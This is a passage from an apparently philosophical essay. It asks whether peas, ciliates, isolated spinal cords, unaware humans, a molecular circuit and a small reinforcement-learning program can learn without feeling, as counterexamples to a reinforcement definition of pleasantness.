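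A simple formula shows how this could work. Let the probability of contracting at the weak tap be

p = p₀ + s(1 − aⁿ) − hn,

where n is the number of pairs the cell has already received, p₀ is its initial probability of contracting, s is the most that sensitisation can add, a sets how quickly sensitisation builds up and h is the amount of habituation per pair. With the invented values p₀ = 0.2, s = 0.3, a = 0.5 and h = 0.03, the probability rises from 20% on the first trial to 37% on the fourth, and falls back to 23% by the tenth. No term in the formula depends on whether the weak tap came before the strong one or at some other time.

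Associative learning could also explain the curve, if the cells first learn that a weak tap signals a strong one and then respond less to the weak tap as they habituate to the strong one. Gershman suggests that individual cells may carry out "non-trivial learning algorithms". The shape of the curve is consistent with both this account and sensitisation followed by habituation.

The choice of stimuli adds to the problem because the weak tap already makes some cells contract, so it is not neutral. The weak tap is also the same kind of stimulus as the strong tap, so a cell that became more sensitive to vibration would respond more to both. As with light touches on *Mimosa*, this would be alpha conditioning, so the claim depends on an unpaired control group.

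The press accounts do not mention an unpaired group, and designing one for *Stentor* takes care. The usual method of halving the interval would deliver a tap every 22.5 seconds. Many cells would still be contracted from a strong tap when the next weak one came, so the unpaired group would respond less for a reason unrelated to learning.

A fairer comparison would space the pairs 90 seconds apart and give the unpaired group alternating weak and strong taps, one every 45 seconds. Both groups would then receive each kind of tap equally often. Each weak tap would come 45 seconds after the last strong one in the unpaired group and 89 seconds after it in the paired group. Sensitisation that fades with time should therefore make the unpaired cells respond more. If the paired cells responded more, sensitisation would be an unlikely explanation.

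An experiment could also use light as one of the signals, since *Stentor* contracts in response to light too. Half the cells would receive a strong tap after a dim light but not after a weak tap, and the other half would receive it after the weak tap but not after the light. General sensitisation should raise the response to both signals in both groups, while conditioning should mainly raise the response to whichever signal came before the strong tap.

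After failing to condition flatworms with visible light and shock, Kelso and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tried stimuli that should matter more to the worms. They gave 18 worms weak ultraviolet light followed by a shock, but the worms' responses to the light did not increase over five blocks of training. White light followed by strong ultraviolet light did not produce a reliable conditioned response either. These negative results make it less likely that the laboratory reports only successes, but they do not help rule out sensitisation in *Stentor*.

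If the *Stentor* result is conditioning, it is Pavlovian and relevant only to reading (a). The strong tap came one second after the weak tap regardless of what the cell did, so the experiment does not show that an outcome can strengthen or weaken any *Stentor* behaviour.

### Where the conditioning claims stand

Several of these teams have presented their result as a first. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had observed associative conditioning in an individual cell, forty years after Hennessey and colleagues reported it in *Paramecium*. Rambler reports *Stentor* as the first protist (a group that includes amoebae and ciliates) found to be capable of associative learning. Laboratories have tried new organisms more often than they have repeated earlier experiments, so each claim usually depends on a single group.

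Researchers also disagree about whether methods designed for rats and pigeons suit cells. McGivernLab's *Events* announces a workshop in Edinburgh for November 2026, whose organisers call this question unresolved and give *Stentor* and *Amoeba proteus* as examples. The methods may well need adapting, as the timing of taps for *Stentor* shows, but Rescorla's requirement of contingency applies to cells too.

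The table lists the main conditioning claims for plants and single-celled organisms, together with the rhythm experiment on *Physarum*.

| Organism and experiment | CS, then US | Kind of learning | Unpaired control | Independent repetition | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pea, 2016 | Moving air, then blue light | Pavlovian | No | One attempt, which failed | Unsettled; the original baseline did not recur |
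| *Mimosa*, Haney and Armus | Change in lighting, then touch | Pavlovian | None in Haney's; backward order in Armus's | One failure | Doubtful |
| *Mimosa*, Thomas | Light, then touch | Pavlovian | Possibly | None known | Design unpublished |
| *Mimosa*, 2025 thesis | Airflow and vibration | Pavlovian | Unclear | None known | Preliminary |
| *Arabidopsis*, 2020 | Sound, then heat | Pavlovian | Still needed | None known | Sensitisation possible |
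| Tomato, 2025 | Ultrasound, then drought | Pavlovian | Still needed | None known | Sensitisation possible |
| *Paramecium*, escape from a tube | No CS; escape | Instrumental | Not applicable | Mixed results | Faster escape likely, learning doubtful |
| *Paramecium*, baited wire | Wire, then bacteria | Pavlovian or instrumental | No | Effect repeated, but it vanished after stirring | Disputed |
| *Paramecium*, capture of active cells | No CS; capture | Instrumental | Captured regardless of activity | None known | Brief report only |
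| *Paramecium*, vibration and shock | Vibration, then shock | Pavlovian | Yes | None known | Best-controlled claim |
| *Paramecium*, light and current | Brightness, with attractive current | Instrumental procedure, possibly Pavlovian learning | Yoked cells | Partly successful | Disputed |
| *Amoeba proteus*, 2019 | Electric field, with peptide | Pavlovian or instrumental | No | None known | Lasting change, cause unsettled |
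| *Physarum*, 2008 | No CS; regular cold, dry spells | Anticipation of a rhythm | Not applicable | Similar effect in *Amoeba* | Internal oscillations may explain it |
| *Stentor*, 2026 | Weak tap, then strong tap | Pavlovian | None in press accounts | None known | Preprint; sensitisation possible |

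## Whether plants and single cells can be assumed to feel nothing

Even a flawless demonstration of conditioning in a pea or a *Stentor* would count against the reinforcement definition only if the organism felt nothing. The third premise of the argument against the definition is that these organisms feel nothing. Maher writes in *The Indeterminacy of Plant Consciousness* that most knowledgeable people think plants are not conscious, a small minority think they are, and others think we don't know. That makes the premise a reasonable starting point, but some of the reasons people give for it are much better than others.

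### Accepting the conclusion

A defender of the definition can deny the premise and say that any organism that learns in the right way has pleasant or unpleasant feelings, even a plant. Which organisms this includes depends on how the definition is read. On reading (a), under which a state is valenced if it can serve as an unconditioned stimulus, they would have to attribute feelings to *Paramecium* if the experiment with vibration and shock holds up, and to peas if someone confirms the 2016 result. On reading (d), which requires learned control of arbitrary actions, they don't yet have to attribute feelings to any organism without neurons, because no experiment has shown such control in one.

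*Plant emotion revisited* (2026) makes the milder claim that plants have emotion, understood as a process that needs no awareness. Like a claim about functional valence, this does not affect premise 3.

Some people who believe that plants feel do not base feeling on learning, so their view does not support the definition. *G. T. Fechner (1848)*, a 2026 article about a German psychologist who thought plants had souls, suggests that plants may feel because they are so sensitive to their surroundings, without any complex memory. If a plant found drought unpleasant but learned nothing from it, the definition would be wrong for the opposite reason, because it would exclude an unpleasant state. Denying premise 3 therefore saves the definition only if feelings of good and bad occur where learning does and nowhere else.

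### From learning to feeling

Gagliano comes closest to that position. In her 2017 article on plant minds, she argues roughly as follows:

1. Peas learn by association.
2. Learning by association requires an internal value system, by which the organism sorts the cues it meets.
3. An internal value system is a system of feelings.
4. Therefore peas feel.

Taiz, Alkon and colleagues (2019), in *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness*, dispute the first step and argue that the conclusion would not follow anyway. They suspect that the maze produced the original result for undisturbed seedlings, all of which grew towards where the light had last been. In their explanation, a shoot that happened to enter the lit arm during training could not straighten up again, so it would keep growing there. This does not fit the published account well, since Gagliano and colleagues reported that the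 seedlings were still below the fork when training ended.

Mallatt and colleagues' second objection would hold even if the pea result were replicated. They argue that learning by association would not show that peas have feelings. They point out that changes in the connections between a few neurons can fully account for conditioning in a sea slug's gill reflex, so the learning can be explained without feeling. They also appeal to the consensus that Pavlovian learning is nonconscious, but this argument is weaker because Gagliano is challenging that consensus.

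The third step is the weak one. The second is plausible, because something in a conditioned organism must treat some events as mattering more than others. But a thermostat also separates temperatures that trigger heating from those that don't, and nobody thinks it feels cold. Gagliano supports the third step by saying that biologists have long recognised feelings as agents of natural selection. That may be true of animals that have feelings, but it does not show that every system for ranking cues consists of feelings.

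Gagliano also interprets a failure to respond as a sign of a mind. When seedlings tested outside their daylight hours did not follow the fan, she wrote that they had shown a "lack of confidence" in it as a predictor of light. If following the fan and not following it both count as evidence of feeling, the experiment could not have produced evidence against feeling.

Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo, the philosopher who leads the Murcia laboratory, draw a more cautious conclusion. After *Consciousness and cognition in plants* (2021), they returned to the subject in 2023 with an article in the journal *Animal Sentience*, where they proposed learning as a marker of sentience, the capacity for feelings and other experiences. Their argument can be set out in three steps:

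1. Learning is a marker of sentience.
2. Plants appear to learn, and they show other behaviour that resembles cognition in animals.
3. Therefore scientists should treat plants as candidates for sentience.

In a reply published with the article, Baciadonna and others dispute the second step. They found that studies of associative learning in plants either lacked essential controls or did not replicate, so nobody can yet use plant learning as evidence of anything else. This is a fair summary of the evidence so far, though one good experiment could overturn it.

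Dołȩga, Siekierski and Cleeremans (2023) make an objection that would still apply after such an experiment. They argue that to show plants are sentient, researchers would have to find both behaviour like that of sentient animals and something in plants that does the same job as the mechanisms behind that behaviour in animals. This requirement does not call for neurons, so it does not rule plants out from the start. *A critical review of plant sentience* (2024) also concludes that the similarities people cite between plants and animals do not in themselves indicate consciousness.

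### Unlimited associative learning

To link association with feeling, Gagliano cites two articles from 2007 by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study how consciousness evolved. But they do not think simple association is enough for feeling. They explain their present view in a 2020 article with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*.

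Ginsburg and Jablonka borrow their method from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities, such as metabolism and growth, that together are enough for it. Some have proposed heredity that can vary without practical limit as a single sign that a living system with all those capacities must have existed. Ginsburg and Jablonka look for a similar sign of consciousness.

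Ginsburg and Jablonka first list eight capacities that they think would together be enough for a living organism to be conscious. Such an organism shares information widely among its internal systems, binds separate features into whole objects, attends to some things and ignores others, and represents the world and its own body. It also combines information over time, evaluates what it meets, acts through a body, and distinguishes itself from everything else. They then argue that one kind of learning needs all eight capacities. They call it unlimited associative learning, because an organism that has it could never form all the associations open to it in one lifetime.

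This learning has five features that simpler conditioning may lack. No organism in the experiments described so far comes close to showing all five.

| Feature | What the organism must be able to do | Closest result without neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | Learn about a pattern of several features, such as a black and yellow object that buzzes | None |
| Novel stimuli | Learn about a stimulus that triggers no reflex and has no earlier link to reward | *Paramecium*, which rarely reacted to vibration before training |
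| Second-order conditioning | Use one learned signal to learn another | None |
| Trace conditioning | Link two stimuli with a gap between them | *Stentor*, if its response to a weak tap a second before a strong one was conditioning |
| Rewritable values | Adjust quickly when an outcome becomes better or worse | *Paramecium*, which stopped responding when the shocks stopped and relearned when they resumed |

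The last entry gives the experiments too much credit. The *Paramecium* experiment changed whether a shock followed the vibration, whereas a proper test would change how good or bad the outcome was. In the pea experiment, the fan was still running when the light came on, so the seedlings did not have to link events separated in time. The electric field in the amoeba experiment already made cells crawl towards the cathode, so it was not a novel stimulus.

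Gagliano's argument also leaves out much of what the table lists. Birch and colleagues agree that conditioning needs some basic form of evaluation, which is close to her second step. But evaluation is only one of their eight capacities, and they do not claim that it is enough for feeling on its own. Ginsburg and Jablonka apply the same approach to plants in *Sentience in plants: a green red herring?*. They call three arguments for plant consciousness flawed: one based on the idea that all life is sentient, one on a likeness between plant vessels and nerves, and one on the supposed cognitive equality of plants and sentient animals.

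However, a critic cannot use unlimited associative learning to establish premise 3. Birch and colleagues state that it can show which animals are conscious but not which ones aren't. An organism that fails all five tests might still have some simpler kind of experience, and Birch and colleagues accept that their framework is logically compatible with every living thing having such experience.

Even in animals, the evidence is incomplete. Researchers have found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about novel compounds in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but in separate experiments. As far as Birch and colleagues know, nobody has tested whether any of these animals can do all three at once. They think it plausible that most vertebrates, some arthropods such as honey bees, and octopuses and their relatives have all three abilities.

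### Reber's view that every cell feels

The psychologist Arthur Reber holds the view that Birch and colleagues leave open. Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The CBC theory and its entailments*, claim that all living things, and only living things, are conscious, and that their experiences are pleasant or unpleasant. (CBC stands for the cellular basis of consciousness.) Their main argument has five steps:

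1. Even the simplest cells, such as bacteria, learn, remember, make decisions and anticipate events.
2. Unfeeling mechanisms could not produce such a range of abilities.
3. Therefore the first cells were sentient.
4. Evolution rarely discards useful traits.
5. Therefore all later organisms, including plants, are sentient.

Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) replied directly in *Cell consciousness* that there is no convincing evidence that bacteria learn by association. Some bacteria prepare for one change in their surroundings when they detect another, but natural selection built in that link because the two changes often occurred together, and the individual cell learned nothing. Bacteria also steer by comparing the current concentration of a chemical with its concentration a moment ago, and a few molecular reactions explain how they do this.

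These examples count against the second step as well as the first. Biologists can explain, without mentioning feelings, how a mechanism anticipates events and chooses a direction. Reber and colleagues find this "simply inconceivable", but that is only an intuition. Robinson and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they say that the equations for bacterial steering leave no place for consciousness. Physiologists also use equations to describe how neurons fire, and nobody concludes from this that brains feel nothing.

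The fourth step is also doubtful, since Mallatt and colleagues point out that lineages often lose traits. They also ask why, if every cell is conscious, brain damage reduces a person's consciousness when the loss of other cells does not. Reber could answer that a skin cell's feelings belong to the cell and not to the person, but that would weaken his case for plants. If a *Paramecium*'s cell feels, the organism feels, because the organism is that one cell. A pea seedling has many cells, so feelings in its cells would not show that the seedling as a whole finds light pleasant, which is what the definition requires.

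Reber and colleagues call their second argument the emergentist's dilemma. If feeling began with birds, for example, someone has to explain how it arose in the offspring of animals that felt nothing, and Reber and colleagues say nobody has. This is a gap in theories that tie consciousness to nervous systems. But their own view has the same gap at an earlier date, as they admit, because they have to explain how chemistry without feeling became a cell with feeling at the origin of life.

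They also ask why plants would respond to anaesthetics, and even make their own, if they felt no pain. Robinson and colleagues answer that many anaesthetics act on ion channels and other parts that plant cells share with animal cells, so an effect on plants is unsurprising. Plants make sedative compounds as a defence against animals that eat them, and a cell releases these compounds only when it bursts, which is too late to relieve any pain it might feel.

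The published arguments against Premise 3 therefore fail. But this does not show that plants and cells feel nothing, so the premise still needs support of its own.

### Intuition

Many people find it obvious that plants and single cells feel nothing. This intuition deserves some weight, because a definition of pleasantness has to fit most of what people mean by the word. If a definition applied to things that nobody would call pleased, that would be some evidence that it defines something else.

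Intuitions about plants have changed over time. Taiz and colleagues recount that soon after botanists discovered sex in plants, some attributed animal passions to flowers. Erasmus Darwin, Charles Darwin's grandfather, believed that the sexual parts of flowers were real animals with feelings. Intuitions also depend on speed. Time-lapse films of twining stems make plants look like animals with purposes, although Taiz and colleagues say the films are not evidence of purpose. If speeding up a film can change whether someone thinks a plant has a mind, their earlier impression that it lacked one may have come mostly from how slowly it moves.

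Reber and colleagues add that people attribute consciousness to others by resemblance, first to other humans, then to mammals and birds. Someone who reasons this way will not attribute it to peas, whether or not peas feel. Intuition is therefore least reliable for the organisms least like us, such as the plants and single cells the premise is about.

### The absence of neurons

A better argument starts from the human brain:

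1. In people, feelings depend on the brain.
2. Therefore feeling requires a brain, or at least neurons.
3. Plants and single cells have no neurons.
4. Therefore they feel nothing.

Robinson and colleagues give good evidence that human consciousness depends on the brain. Injury to certain brain regions can alter or end consciousness, and electrical stimulation of those regions can produce sensations. The conclusion that organisms without neurons feel nothing goes further than this evidence. A person cannot breathe without lungs, but an earthworm absorbs oxygen through its skin. Similarly, evidence from people cannot show whether a different kind of organism could have some other structure that does the same job as neurons.

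Supporters of plant consciousness have proposed one. They suggest that the phloem, the tissue that carries sugar around a plant, also works like a nervous system. *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* accepts that plants have no anatomical brain but insists that nobody can dismiss a functional equivalent. Mallatt and colleagues looked for one in some detail and found a poor match:

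- The signals that spread through a plant after an injury travel at about a millimetre a second, whereas even slow injury signals in human nerves travel at half a metre to two metres a second.
- Each of these plant signals lasts more than five minutes, and a plant needs between ten minutes and several hours before it can produce another.
- Nobody has recorded electrical signals passing back and forth between parts of a plant, as they do between parts of a conscious brain.
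- The cross-links that would turn the phloem into a network are missing from young seedlings.

Slowness alone is weak evidence that plants feel nothing, since a plant might feel slowly. The missing phloem network matters more here, because the pea experiment used seedlings, which would not yet have had one. If plants feel by means of that network, the seedlings that supposedly learned could not have felt anything.

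These findings make it unlikely that peas have a hidden equivalent of a brain. But they don't apply to *Paramecium* or *Stentor*, which have no phloem and don't need to send signals from root to leaf. For single cells, the argument from missing neurons depends almost entirely on its second step.

### Theories of consciousness

A theory of what consciousness requires could justify that step. Taiz and colleagues rely on work by Todd Feinberg, a neuroscientist, and Jon Mallatt, an evolutionary biologist, who surveyed the brains and behaviour of many animals. On their account, a conscious brain combines detailed maps of what the senses detect, built-in emotional reactions, and associative learning that links the two. Even a pea that learned would have only one of these three components. Feinberg and Mallatt find that only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods such as octopuses meet the criteria.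 Taiz and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of consciousness in plants is "effectively nil".

Mallatt and colleagues do not consider neurons sufficient for consciousness. They treat the roundworm *C. elegans* as nonconscious, although it has a nervous system, because it finds food only by following sensory trails. They contrast it with certain spiders, which looked at a prey animal from the top of a cylinder, climbed down to where they could no longer see it, and usually chose the path that led to it. In their view, no plant experiment has shown comparable planning, because none has removed the stimulus the plant could follow.

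These criteria began as signs of consciousness. Mallatt and colleagues say they started by assuming that animals with advanced learning about rewards feel emotions, and that animals with detailed sensory maps have conscious images. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they imply only that organisms with these features are conscious. Concluding that organisms without them are not conscious also requires assuming that the features are necessary, which Birch and colleagues decline to assume about their own marker.

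Taiz and colleagues also argue that plants do not need consciousness. They reason that plants stay in one place and have little energy to spare, so natural selection would not have given them mental faculties that use a lot of it. But the only consciousness known to use a lot of energy is the kind that brains produce. If something that used less energy could produce feeling, a plant's limited energy would not rule feeling out. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that feeling needs something like a brain.

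Theorists also disagree. Robinson and colleagues write that all the standard theories restrict consciousness to organisms with neurons and a sufficiently complex brain. Yet their list of major theories includes integrated information theory, which they describe as implying that even simple nonliving systems have some consciousness. Someone who accepts that theory will reject premise 3 for reasons unrelated to learning. Most of the other theories on the list support the premise, because they require an elaborate exchange of information that nobody has found in a plant or a single cell.

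### Circular arguments on both sides

Gagliano told Mongabay, in *Are plants conscious* (2019), that scientists who accept without question that only brains produce consciousness are prone to biased reasoning. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats a lack of neurons as proof that an organism feels nothing, because the two sides disagree about whether feeling needs neurons. But they also disagree about whether learning is enough for feeling, so her own argument from learning in peas does not prove that they feel.

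Suppose a critic is 90% sure that a pea that learned by association would still feel nothing. If the definition concerns felt valence, reading (a) implies that such a pea would feel, so the critic can give that version of the definition at most a 10% chance of being true. But by the same reasoning, someone who began by giving the definition a 30% chance should have given the pea at least a 30% chance of feeling. The argument is a reason to doubt the definition only if the critic's confidence comes from evidence that does not already assume the definition is false.

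Some of the evidence for premise 3 fails this test. Feinberg and Mallatt require advanced learning for emotional feeling because they hold that simple learning can occur without consciousness, as in a spinal cord cut off from the brain. Defenders of the definition who think simple learning is enough will not accept a criterion that assumes otherwise, but they still have to answer the evidence for it.

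A critic can support premise 3 with other evidence that doesn't depend on a rival theory of valence. The theory that consciousness depends on feedback between levels of processing comes largely from research on vision and makes no claim about rewards or pleasure. If it is right, an organism without such feedback has no experiences, and therefore no pleasant ones. This support is only moderate, because it extends a theory about brains to organisms that have none, and because Mallatt and colleagues concede that researchers understand electrical signals in plants far less well than those in animals. The support is weaker still for single cells, where it is unclear what would count as the relevant kind of feedback.

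Maher doubts that the premise is definitely true or false. When people call a creature conscious, they rely on many features that usually occur together, and Maher proposes that there is no fact about whether plants are conscious. The definition of felt valence would still be wrong if Maher is right. A pea either learns or does not, so on reading (a) a pea that learned would definitely have a pleasant or unpleasant state, even though there would be no fact about whether it feels anything.

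In *Experiment Rather Than Define*, a letter replying to Taiz and colleagues, Maher accuses them of exaggerating the role of definitions. The complaint is reasonable when the dispute is about whether peas learn, because better experiments could settle that. But more experiments on peas will not show whether learning is enough for feeling, because a pea cannot report whether it feels anything.

Birch and colleagues propose testing people, who can report what they experience, to see whether they learn about a stimulus they say they never experienced. They predict that simple conditioning may still occur in such cases, but that trace conditioning and the other advanced forms will not. This result would be evidence about learning and feeling that doesn't depend on anyone's view of plants.

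## Whether neuronless learning is the strongest case against the definition

Any system that learns by reinforcement and feels nothing would refute the reinforcement definition, so a critic does not have to rely on peas or ciliates. But an example will persuade people only if they are confident that the system learns in the sense the definition specifies and that it feels nothing.

The claim that organisms without neurons can learn is less well supported than the claim that they feel nothing. Most people are fairly sure that a pea feels nothing, but the only published attempt to repeat the pea experiment failed. The *Stentor* result may be sensitisation, and no independent laboratory appears to have repeated the vibration-and-shock experiment on *Paramecium*. Even if all three results hold up, they count only against reading (a), on which a state is valenced if it can serve as an unconditioned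 stimulus.

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, Mason and Lavery (2022) discuss several other learners that may feel nothing. They wanted to know which behaviours could show that fish feel pain, so they ruled out any behaviour that also occurs in subjects they assume to be unfeeling. Besides plants and protozoa, these subjects are spinal cords disconnected from the brain, mammals and birds without a cerebrum (decerebrate animals), and people who are unaware of a stimulus. Mason and Lavery concede that each assumption is open to challenge, including the one that feeling requires a nervous system. A critic can use the same subjects to test the definition.

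### Spinal cords cut off from the brain

When researchers cut a rat's spinal cord in the upper back, signals no longer pass between its brain and its hind legs. The cord below the cut can still learn to keep a leg raised. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes the usual procedure. The rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging down and an electrode taped to one paw. When the leg is extended, the electrode touches salt solution and completes a circuit. A computer then shocks a muscle in the leg, which makes the leg flex, and stops the shock once the leg is up.

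*Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* reports that rats trained in this way held the leg up for longer and longer. The legs of their yoked partners, which could not control the shocks, reacted but did not stay up longer, so the shocks alone cannot explain the change.

The trained rats also did better than their yoked partners in later tests, but perhaps only because the uncontrollable shocks had harmed the partners. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* describes a third group that received no shocks at first. When all three groups could later control the shock, the trained rats learned faster than the unshocked ones, so training had helped them. The yoked rats failed to learn, and this deficit lasted more than 24 hours. According to *Maladaptive spinal plasticity opposes spinal learning and recovery in spinal cord injury*, more than one research group has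 found that such training helps the spinal cord learn later. No conditioning claim about an organism without neurons has comparable support.

It is less clear what kind of learning this is. *Maladaptive spinal plasticity* classes it as instrumental because the shock depends on what the leg does. But leg extension also predicts the shock, and the shock makes the leg flex. The cord may therefore have learned a Pavlovian association, so that sensory input from the extended leg comes to trigger flexion by itself. Leg position did not predict the shock for the yoked rats, so comparing them with the trained rats cannot rule this out.

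*Updating perspectives* also reports that the learning depended on the start of the shock, not its end. This counts against the idea that relief from shock rewarded flexion, but it fits either a Pavlovian association or the shock punishing extension. To separate these two, an experimenter could check that a tail shock does not itself raise the leg, then shock the tail whenever the leg was extended. If the cord still learned to keep the leg up, a conditioned flexion reflex could not explain the learning.

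Mason and Lavery cite separate experiments in which the isolated cord learned that a cue signalled a shock, so the cord is a strong counterexample to reading (a) whether or not the leg training is instrumental. If the leg training is instrumental, the cord also counts against reading (b), which counts a state as valenced if it changes the frequency of the behaviour that produces it.

Mason and Lavery assume that the cord feels nothing because, in animals with brains, feeling depends on the brain. People whose spinal cords are completely severed still pull their legs away from harmful stimuli, although they report no feeling in them. This evidence is incomplete because people report feelings using their brains, and the cord could not report a feeling of its own. A pea cannot report anything either, but the evidence about the cord at least comes from a species whose members can say what they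 feel.

Some spinal learning is not a counterexample. *Metaplasticity and behavior* describes animals that received food for strengthening a spinal reflex. After long training, the change persisted after the cord was cut. The animals had working brains when they received the food and learned, and the cord only stored the result.

Decerebrate animals can learn more than an isolated spinal cord can. A rat placed head-down on a slope normally turns to face uphill. Mason and Lavery report that decerebrate rats, like intact ones, learned to suppress this movement when it led to a tail shock. Decerebrate pigeons learned to peck a key for food, but this is weaker evidence of instrumental learning, since intact pigeons will peck a lit key that merely signals grain.

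However, it is harder to be sure that decerebrate animals feel nothing. After an injury, decerebrate rats cry out, turn to the wound and lick it, and may try to escape or attack. They go back to grooming as soon as the harmful stimulus stops, whereas an intact rat goes on licking the wound and avoids the experimenter. Scientists generally regard decerebrate animals as free of pain, but Mason and Lavery still find the experiments disturbing. The more an animal can learn, the more reason we have to suspect that it feels something, so a critic who moves from spinal cords to decerebrate animals can be more confident that they learn but less confident that they feel nothing.

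### Learning without awareness in people

People can report what they experience, so they might seem to provide the best test. In Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues' *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008), people chose whether to respond to symbols flashed too briefly between masking images to be seen. They came to favour the symbols associated with winning money over those associated with losing it. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found the same kind of learning, but only when people attended to the place where the hidden symbol appeared.

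Later experiments with stricter checks on awareness have mostly failed to find instrumental conditioning without it. *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) is one example. A second experiment, *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2022), gave people 120 chances to gamble on a masked symbol. Gambling on one symbol always won a token, and gambling on the other always lost one. After each trial, participants judged the symbol's shape and said whether they were guessing, so the team could remove trials on which they had probably seen it.

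On the remaining trials, 27 participants showed almost no ability to tell the winning symbol from the losing one. Their average score was 0.07, where zero means no discrimination and the team expected about 0.7 if people were learning. The data were nearly four times as likely if there was no learning as if there was learning of roughly the expected size. But people saw the symbols on too few trials for the team to show learning on those trials either. The experiment is therefore evidence against unconscious learning, but it doesn't show that people would have learned if they had been aware of the symbols.

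The evidence on fear is similar. Mertens and Engelhard (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, assessed 41 studies in which people received a signal and an unpleasant stimulus, supposedly without knowing that the two were linked. Findings of learning were less common in the better studies, and there were signs that positive results were more likely to be published. Mertens and Engelhard found no convincing evidence for conditioning without awareness of the link.

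Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, tested this without hiding any stimulus. Participants heard a word, felt a vibration on one hand and then heard either a neutral sound or a loud noise. The combination of word and hand predicted the loud noise. Fifty people worked out the rule and 31 did not, and only those who worked it out showed signs of learning in their brains' electrical activity. The two groups already differed in attention-related activity before the loud noises began, so attention may explain both the awareness and the learning.

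Some evidence supports the other side. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, found that people showed conditioned sweating only if they knew which stimulus signalled danger, whereas conditioned startle did not depend on this knowledge.

Even a clear positive result in these experiments would not refute the definition. The experimenters hid the signal or the rule, but participants still felt the shock, heard the noise or saw the money they had won. A counterexample would need a reinforcing state that the person does not feel.

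Mason and Lavery review a few cases that come closer. Former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported no effect. Monkeys with damage to the visual cortex, which leaves part of the visual field blind, learned to look in a particular direction when this made a signal for juice appear in the blind area. But a very faint good feeling might be hard to report, and an unseen signal for juice might still make a monkey feel better. People can also acquire conditioned responses while asleep, when they may not feel the unconditioned stimulus either. But they might feel it briefly and then forget.

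People are therefore a poor source of counterexamples at present. Their reports can show that someone did not see a cue, but it is much harder to show that a reinforcer produced no feeling at all.

### A molecular circuit and a small program

A critic can avoid disputes over experiments by describing a mechanism that would learn. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* (Fernando, Liekens and colleagues, 2008) proposes a set of interacting genes that would let a bacterium associate two chemicals.

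The first chemical makes the cell produce a response protein from the start. The second does so only if the cell also contains enough of a "weight" protein, which it initially lacks. The learning comes from the rule for making this protein. Leaving out the exact shapes of the curves, the rule is

dw/dt = v·f(p)·g(u) − δw.

Here w is the amount of weight protein, p the amount of response protein and u the amount of the second chemical. The functions f and g rise from near zero towards one as p and u increase, v is the maximum rate of production and δ is the rate of decay. The cell makes the weight protein only when the response and the second chemical occur together. This protein decays slowly, so the second chemical can produce the response by itself for some time afterwards.

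In a simulation, the second chemical alone had no effect at first. After a single 20-minute pairing with the first chemical, it produced a response by itself more than eight hours later. The effect would last about ten and a half hours.

The circuit would pass a comparison with an unpaired control, but it does not meet Rescorla's requirement of contingency. The equation does not reduce w when the first chemical arrives without the second, so the circuit would learn from chance coincidences even if the first chemical was just as likely without the second. It also would not show blocking, because one good predictor would not stop it from learning about another.

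According to the equation, a trained circuit makes more weight protein each time the second chemical alone triggers a response. Its memory fades because time passes, not because the prediction has failed. Fernando and colleagues nonetheless say that the circuit shows extinction, the loss of a conditioned response when the CS keeps appearing without the US. In *An Account of Models of Molecular Circuits for Associative Learning*, Li, Fattah and colleagues (2022) have since modelled related circuits that include a way of breaking an association.

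Fernando and colleagues offered a preliminary design for building their circuit in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, but their results come from a simulation. Cvrčková and Konrádová note that any gene network with parts that can switch between two stable states could in principle store associations. These models make it more plausible that a cell could learn, but they are not evidence that peas or *Paramecium* do.

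The simplest case of all is a very small reinforcement-learning program. Suppose a program chooses between two buttons and keeps a number, Q, for each. After pressing a button, it updates that button's number by

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is 1 if the press earned a reward and 0 if it did not, and α sets the speed of learning. The program usually presses the button with the higher number, but sometimes chooses at random. If only the left button earns a reward, Q starts at zero and α is 0.1, the left button's number reaches 0.1 after one press, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten. If the rewards then switch sides, the program gradually comes to prefer the right button.

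The program's rewards change how often it repeats the actions that produced them, as reading (b) requires. The difference r − Q is a teaching signal, as in reading (c). Because either button can become the preferred one, the program also meets reading (d), which requires learning arbitrary actions. Anyone can check this by reading the program.

Someone could also do the same calculations with a pencil, and few people would think that the paper enjoyed the rewards. A defender of the definition might reply that pressing a button in a program is not behaviour, or that a reward is only a number somebody called a reward. But the definition as stated requires only that a state strengthen behaviour through learning, and the program could control a toy that turned left or right. The defender would have to add a condition to exclude the toy.

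### How the cases compare

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each case meets the two standards. The last column concerns the reinforcing state itself, so the case of people who feel a shock but miss the signal for it rates poorly there.

| Case | Readings it could count against | Confidence that it learns in that sense | Confidence that the reinforcing state is unfelt |
|---|---|---|---|
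| Pea | (a) | Low | High |
| *Stentor*, weak and strong taps | (a) | Low without an unpaired control | Fairly high |
| *Paramecium*, vibration and shock | (a) | Moderate | Fairly high |
| Isolated spinal cord | (a), and (b) if the leg training is instrumental | High for (a), moderate for (b) | High |
| Decerebrate rat | (a) and (b) | High for (a), fairly high for (b) | Moderate |
| Person unaware of a signal or rule | (a) or (b) | Low | Very low |
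| Molecular circuit | (a) | High for the design, which so far exists as a simulation | High |
| Small program | (b), (c) and (d) | Practically certain | High |

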